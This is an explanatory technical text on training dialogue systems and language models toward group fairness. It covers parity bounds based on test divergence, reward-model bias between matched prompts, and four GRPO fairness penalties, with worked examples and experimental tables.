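A developer who finds a parity gap can try to close it by changing how the system learns. In Sicilia and Alikhani's approach, the developer picks target texts that already satisfy score parity, then trains the system to imitate them by writing texts with similar scores. The framework comes from *LEATHER* (2022), their earlier work on making dialogue systems sound human, in which they ran the same tests on human and generated conversations and compared the results.

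### Imitating an equitable target

They measure the quality of the imitation by the test divergence:

TD = E|s(D, A) − s(D̂, A)|

Here D is a target text and D̂ is the system's text for the same context. If the target profile of a chemist scores 0.7 for agency and the system's profile scores 0.5, that context contributes 0.2 to the average.

The targets must form an equitable goal, so they must be balanced between the two groups and satisfy score parity. Theorem 3.1 then guarantees that the system's parity gap is at most twice its test divergence.

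The proof is short. Write x for the average score of the targets, which is the same in both groups, and m₀ and m₁ for the system's averages. Because the goal is balanced, each group contributes half of the test divergence:

TD = ½ E[|s(D, 0) − s(D̂, 0)| | A = 0] + ½ E[|s(D, 1) − s(D̂, 1)| | A = 1]

An average of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute difference between the averages, so

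TD ≥ ½|x − m₀| + ½|x − m₁| ≥ ½|m₀ − m₁| = Δ/2

The last inequality holds because going from m₀ to m₁ by way of x can't be shorter than going directly.

The argument uses balance only in its first line, to give each group a weight of one half. If a share p of the contexts involves the group, the weights are 1 − p and p, and the same argument shows that the gap is at most TD divided by the smaller weight. If women appear in 10 per cent of the contexts, the gap could be as much as ten times the test divergence. A system can then imitate the targets well on average and still do badly on the small group.

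The converse of the theorem is false. If every target profile scores 1 for accuracy and every profile from the system scores 0, the gap is zero but the test divergence is 1, the worst possible value.

The bound can also be useless for a system that imitates perfectly. Suppose that for every context, half of the target texts score 0 and half score 1, and the system reproduces this exactly. A target text and a system text drawn independently will differ in score half the time, so the test divergence is 0.5 and the theorem only guarantees a gap of at most 1, even though the true gap is zero. Test divergence is informative mainly when the texts for one context all get similar scores, as they should when the test measures pronoun correctness but probably won't when it measures sentiment.

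### Learning from unbalanced conversations

Equitable targets may be hard to find, so Sicilia and Alikhani also ask when a system can learn from ordinary human conversations. Theorem 3.2 requires two main assumptions.

The first, context-awareness, is that people who know the context write in a way that matches the equitable goal. Someone who knows a conversation is about a female scientist won't call her "he". The second, context-preservation, is that each group appears in the same mix of contexts in the human data as in the goal. This would fail if the goal concerned Asian men and the human data concerned Asian women.

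Write b for the share of the less common group in the human data. Under these assumptions,

TD on the goal ≤ TD on the human data / (2b)

Combined with Theorem 3.1, this means the parity gap is at most 1/b times the test divergence on the human data. If a third of the conversations are about women, the gap is at most three times that divergence.

This result is weaker than the phrase "biased training data" suggests, because its assumptions imply that the human data already satisfy score parity. Context-preservation means that each context has the same weight within its group as in the goal, and context-awareness means that the texts in each context have the same average score as in the goal, so each group's average matches the goal's. The theorem also assumes that the text and the attribute are independent given the context. The human data can therefore differ from the goal only in balance,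 for example by containing two conversations about men for every one about women.

The theorem doesn't apply if human writers give women less credit for leadership. It also doesn't apply to the website where writers treated equally senior scientists alike but most of the women were early in their careers. With the same people and the same way of writing, the gap of 0.2 would remain, so no equitable goal could meet both assumptions.

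For a training set of m conversations, the bound on the human data has a further term:

√((log|Θ| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

Θ is the set of possible settings of the system's parameters, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters and 100,000 conversations, this term is more than 7. A test divergence can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful numerical guarantee for such a network.

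Sicilia and Alikhani use the term to compare training methods instead. Downsampling, a common way to balance a dataset, discards examples from the larger group. Keeping a sixth of the data makes the term about 2.4 times as large, so a system might learn more from the full, unbalanced set. They leave a formal comparison to future work but tested the idea in an experiment.

### The guessing game

The experiment used GuessWhat?!, a game in which a system asks questions about a picture to identify an object. Pictures with men outnumbered pictures with women by about two to one.

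All three methods first trained the system on human games and then had it play against an automated partner. The baseline, cooperative learning, used only machine games in the second phase. The LEATHER method added human games back in. The downsampling method also added them back, but with equal numbers of male and female pictures, which left less than a sixth of the original data.

The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The gaps and test divergences use the error score, which counts missed and wrong mentions of gender. The last column is the share of conversations in which human annotators judged the gendered words correct.

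| Method | Gap (female / male) | Test divergence (female / male) | Judged correct (female / male) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.6 / 23.7 | 28.8 / 33.5 | 52 / 72 |
| LEATHER | 29.1 / 14.7 | 27.2 / 29.7 | 68 / 64 |
| Downsampling | 35.8 / 2.3 | 28.9 / 30.7 | 66 / 66 |

LEATHER and downsampling both had smaller gaps than the baseline. Human-judged correctness for men fell from 72 per cent with the baseline to 64 per cent with LEATHER, although Sicilia and Alikhani write that LEATHER improved on the baseline across all metrics. Downsampling did slightly better than LEATHER on human-judged correctness for men and identified the right object more often (58.0 per cent of games against 56.9), although they describe it as worse on everything except the male gap.

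The gap was less than twice the test divergence in all six cases, as the theorem requires when its conditions hold. But twice the divergence ranged only from 54 to 67, while the gaps ranged from 2 to 53. Ranking the methods by test divergence also put some in the wrong order. Downsampling had a much smaller female gap than the baseline but a slightly larger divergence. It also had a smaller male gap than LEATHER but a larger divergence.

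If the targets contain no errors, we can use the two measures together to find the system's error rates for A = 0 and A = 1. Sicilia and Alikhani argue that the human conversations have a test divergence of zero under their labels, which would mean that this condition holds. The system's test divergence is then the average of the two error rates, and the gap is the difference between them.

| Method | Error rates, female test | Error rates, male test |
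|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% and 3% | 45% and 22% |
| LEATHER | 42% and 13% | 37% and 22% |
| Downsampling | 47% and 11% | 32% and 30% |

In the female test, LEATHER reduced the higher error rate by 13 points, but the lower one rose by 10, so almost half of the reduction in the gap came from new mistakes in the group that had been doing well. Downsampling nearly closed the male gap, but the resulting system was wrong in about three out of ten cases for both groups. These rates are approximate because a human conversation that used a word for the gender still counts as wrong if another conversation about the same picture didn't use one.

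Sicilia and Alikhani also chose the labels so that the human data would meet the assumptions of Theorem 3.2, which means the experiment tests the theory in its best case. They warn users to check those assumptions on other data.

The test is also small. The equity results come from one training run per method, so we don't know how much they would change with a different random seed. Two annotators each judged 50 conversations per method. Even if every percentage in the last column is based on 100 independent judgements, the standard error of a difference between two methods is about 7 points. The fall of 8 points for men could easily be chance, and the rise of 16 points for women is suggestive at best.

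### Rewards have no common zero

Chatbot developers often use a different kind of training, in which the model learns from scores instead of target texts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. These scores aren't comparable between prompts, which is a problem for using the reward as the scoring function and training until both groups get the same average.

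Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to one prompt, where a person has marked the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response y₁ beats y₂ for prompt x depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Suppose two answers to a woman's question get rewards of 2 and 3, and two answers to a man's question get 5 and 6. Subtracting 3 from both of the man's rewards doesn't change the predicted preferences, but it reduces the gap between the averages from 3 to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves these predictions unchanged, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that only differences in scores matter. The training data therefore can't determine whether the woman's answers are worse than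 the man's.

Demir and colleagues measured how large such shifts are in one current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male), where the difference should not have mattered. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers kept the responses that contained no words to swap, so they could score identical text under both prompts.

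| Comparison | Average difference in reward | Share of comparisons in which the first prompt got more |
|---|---|---|
| White minus black | +0.243 | 69.0% |
| Male minus female | +0.236 | 73.8% |

The same answer scored about 0.24 higher, on the reward model's own scale, if the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. The white prompt raised scores by 0.331 for answers written for a white person, but by 0.153 for answers written for a black person. Demir and colleagues divide this into a constant preference of about 0.24 for the white prompt and a bonus of about 0.09 when a response is scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15.

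The constant part does no harm in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method they used. GRPO subtracts the average reward of all the responses to a prompt and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so a shift shared by all of them disappears. The bonus remains because it affects which response scores best for a given prompt. If the reward model gives warmer answers a higher score when the prompt mentions a woman, GRPO will train the language model to write more warmly to women.

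The direction of such preferences varies between reward models. Kumar and colleagues put identity statements in the response instead of the prompt. They found that models trained on Reddit votes tended to favour "I am black." over "I am white.", while those trained on Anthropic's preference data tended to do the opposite. The underlying language models had different preferences before this training, but training on the same Reddit data made their preferences similar. This suggests that most of the bias came from the preference data.

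### Four ways to connect matched prompts

GRPO never compares the responses to two different prompts, so Demir and colleagues tried four ways of adding such a comparison.

Response Matching compares next-token probabilities. Given the same text so far, the model should assign nearly the same probabilities whether the prompt mentions a man or a woman. This also penalises harmless differences, such as those in pronouns.

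Reward Symmetrization scores each response under both prompts, swapping words like "she" and "he" where necessary, and trains on the average of the two rewards. A response that does well only under its own prompt therefore gets a lower reward than it would from that prompt alone. But the average doesn't penalise the gap between the two rewards, so a response with rewards of 10 and 2 beats one with 5 and 5.

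Reward Expectation Matching is the closest to score parity. Write μ and μ′ for the average rewards of the responses to the two prompts, each scored under its own prompt. Training adds a penalty of

½(μ − μ′)²

which is zero only if the averages are equal. When the man's responses have the higher average, his better responses lose credit and the woman's gain it, in proportion to the gap. The penalty applies to each pair of prompts separately, so an advantage for men on one topic can't offset an advantage for women on another. Like score parity, it is equally satisfied by raising the lower average and by lowering the higher one, though the ordinary reward still encourages good responses for both.

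This method has the same problem, because scores under different prompts aren't on a common scale. If the model writes the same answers for both people but the reward model scores them 0.24 higher under the man's prompt, the method counts the answers as unequal and corrects for a difference that doesn't exist.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching fixes this by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. Let x be the woman's prompt and x′ the man's, with responses y and y′, and let τ be the rule that swaps the group words. The method penalises two differences:

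E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))]

E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))]

The first comparison is between the woman's responses and the man's, with his rewritten to refer to a woman, and the second is the reverse. Any constant specific to a prompt cancels out.

Rescoring also changes what the method equalises. Suppose a model recommends gentle rides at a theme park when the prompt mentions a girl and fast rides when it mentions a boy. The reward model gives each list 5 under the prompt it was written for and 3 under the other. The ordinary averages are both 5, so Reward Expectation Matching has no difference to penalise. But under each prompt, the list written for it scores 2 more than the other list, and the transformed method penalises both differences. The transformed method requires responses that would be equally good for the same person, whereas equal raw rewards only require each person's response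 to score equally well by a standard that may itself be a stereotype.

Demir and colleagues made the swap with fixed rules that recognise phrases like "Black Friday" and choose between "him" and "his" from the neighbouring words. The rules don't change names, and they swap words for other people in the text, so a man's advice to his son becomes a woman's advice to her daughter. A language model could do the rewriting more carefully, but it would be slower and might add biases of its own.

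### What the training prevented

Demir and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter language model and first trained it on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, so that it would start with as little group bias as possible. They then compared the four methods with ordinary GRPO over 1,000 training steps, using only pairs for which the group should not matter.

One forced-choice test compared the odds of a "yes" across groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Another used multiple-choice questions that call for equal treatment. For open-ended answers, three language model judges assessed whether the advice, the tone and the assumptions about the person's ability would stay the same for another group, and whether the answer commented on the group unprompted.

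| Method | Forced-choice tests | Typical failures in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Largest gap in decisions, lowest accuracy on equal-treatment questions | Stereotypes, different advice and tone, remarks about the group |
| Response Matching | Good results | Short phrases about the group, after which the answers drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Better than ordinary GRPO | Whole paragraphs of commentary about the group |
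| Reward Expectation Matching | Better than ordinary GRPO, but a far larger decision gap than at the start | Remarks about identity or diversity, different advice |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Better than ordinary GRPO | Mostly unnecessary remarks and disclaimers |

All the methods ended with similar rewards on prompts that mentioned no people, so the fairer models had not become less helpful. The transformed method got the highest scores from the judges. When someone asked how to help their "black grandma" find a Medicare plan, the model trained with ordinary GRPO recommended "culturally competent, patient-centered support", but it gave no such advice for a white grandmother. The model trained with the transformed method gave similar advice for both, and its pair of answers scored 95 out of 100, compared with 47 for the ordinary GRPO pair.

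Response Matching shows why forced-choice tests are a poor substitute for reading a model's open-ended answers. A multiple-choice answer depends on one token, but an open-ended answer has hundreds, and a small difference at any of them can change what follows. If pairs of answers had a 1 per cent chance of diverging at each token, 95 per cent of pairs would have diverged by the 300th. In one example, the model gave a white person general advice on saving money but directed a Black person to Black-led organisations and churches. BBQ, a well-known multiple-choice test of stereotypes, didn't distinguish between the methods, and even ordinary GRPO looked less biased on it than the starting model.

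None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was at the start, though Demir and colleagues conclude that the methods did slow the growth of bias. The transformed method didn't fully equalise the rewards it was designed to equalise. After training, responses written for a group still scored between 0.41 and 0.97 higher under that group's prompt than responses swapped in from the other group. Doubling the weight of the penalty further reduced the gap in yes-or-no decisions but also lowered the general reward and the judges' scores.

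The judges' scores are weaker evidence than they look, because each judge saw only one response and had to imagine the other. In one pair, a model trained with ordinary GRPO designed a class assignment on political data for a male student and another for a female student. It justified the first by its value for a technical career and the second by the chance to show creativity, yet the pair scored 86 out of 100. A judge who saw both answers might have scored it lower. Agreement between the judges was also only fair after allowing for chance.

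### Deciding which pairs to equalise

The method requires someone to decide beforehand for which prompts the group matters. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts, 1,636 about race and 946 about gender, from public collections of medical questions, general requests and facts about well-known people. One language model wrote both versions of each prompt, and another sorted the pairs according to a policy the researchers had developed with experts.

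| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group should not matter | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Group matters | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Either approach is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

Demir and colleagues acknowledge that these labels rest on contestable judgements about when the group should change an answer. They label positively framed requests "group should not matter" unless there is a reason to decide otherwise, and a "group matters" label has to identify what should differ. They plan to release the pairs but not the scoring rubrics, because they don't want to present their judgements as the truth. Labelling errors matter most in medicine. Of the 1,144 medical pairs, 77 per cent are labelled "group should not matter", and if some of those labels are wrong, the training would discourage a difference that a patient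 needs.

Another experiment mixed all prompt types except those where either approach was acceptable. The researchers applied a fairness method only where the group should not matter and used the ordinary reward elsewhere. The judges' scores for answers where the group matters fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near their starting level under both fairness methods tested. But the transformed method did worse than ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that call for a difference. Its advantage in yes-or-no decisions also disappeared because the gap grew to the same size under every method.

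### Changing the reward instead

Developers can also train a model without comparing prompts. *BiasGRPO* (2026) rewards a language model for unbiased text and scores each response separately. For a harmful quality such as toxicity, this can still limit the parity gap. If neither group's average exceeds 0.02, the gap can't exceed 0.02. This limit doesn't apply to agency or accuracy, where good texts score high and one group's average can fall well below the other's.

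*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) puts the fairness requirement into the reward model. For each human-labelled pair of responses, the reward model gives a probability that the preferred response is better. The paper's main constraint requires the average of this probability to be about the same for every group. The constraint depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so it works even though rewards have no common scale across prompts.

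Choi and colleagues call this demographic parity, but it is closer to accuracy parity because it equalises how well the reward model predicts people's preferences across groups. It doesn't require those preferences to be fair. If annotators prefer condescending answers for women and respectful answers for men, and the reward model predicts both preferences with 80 per cent confidence, it satisfies the constraint exactly. A language model trained with that reward model will learn to give women condescending answers.

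They also present a theorem that fairness carries over from the reward model to the language model. Under this theorem, training with the constrained reward never leaves a larger disparity than training with an ordinary one, apart from a small error term. The proof assumes that less disparity in the rewards always means less disparity in the resulting texts. This assumption can fail when we measure disparity by how often each group gets a certain kind of answer.

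For example, suppose a model gives direct advice in 50 per cent of its answers to women and 80 per cent of its answers to men, and vague advice in the rest. Annotators prefer the direct answer 80 per cent of the time when the user is a woman and 50 per cent of the time when the user is a man. An ordinary reward model learns to score direct advice ln 4 higher than vague advice in answers to women, and to score the two equally in answers to men. In the standard form of this training, with the penalty for departing from the original model set to 1, the odds of a direct answer to a woman rise from 1:1 to 4:1. Women then get direct advice 80 per cent of the time, the same as men.

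Under the exact constraint, the reward model must agree with annotators equally well for both groups. For men, its average agreement is one half whatever it predicts, because the annotators are evenly split. Its agreement for women must therefore also be one half, which requires it to have no preference. The language model learns nothing from this reward and stays at 50 and 80 per cent, so the constrained reward leaves the larger gap.

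The experiments by Choi and colleagues are more encouraging, although they don't settle whether the theorem works in practice. On BBQ questions without enough information to answer, their main constraint reduced the bias score of Google's Gemma-2-2B from 14.7 to 6.8, with almost no change in accuracy. The scores of two other small models fell less. The reward model picked the answers itself in this test, so the result doesn't show what a language model trained on its rewards would write.

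For open-ended text, the reward model chose one of ten generated responses to each prompt. With the constrained reward models, the chosen responses from Gemma were 19 to 46 per cent as toxic as responses taken directly from the model. For the other two models, the figure was 91 to 100 per cent. These are averages over all groups, so a system could achieve them by removing most of the toxicity from texts about one group and very little from texts about another.
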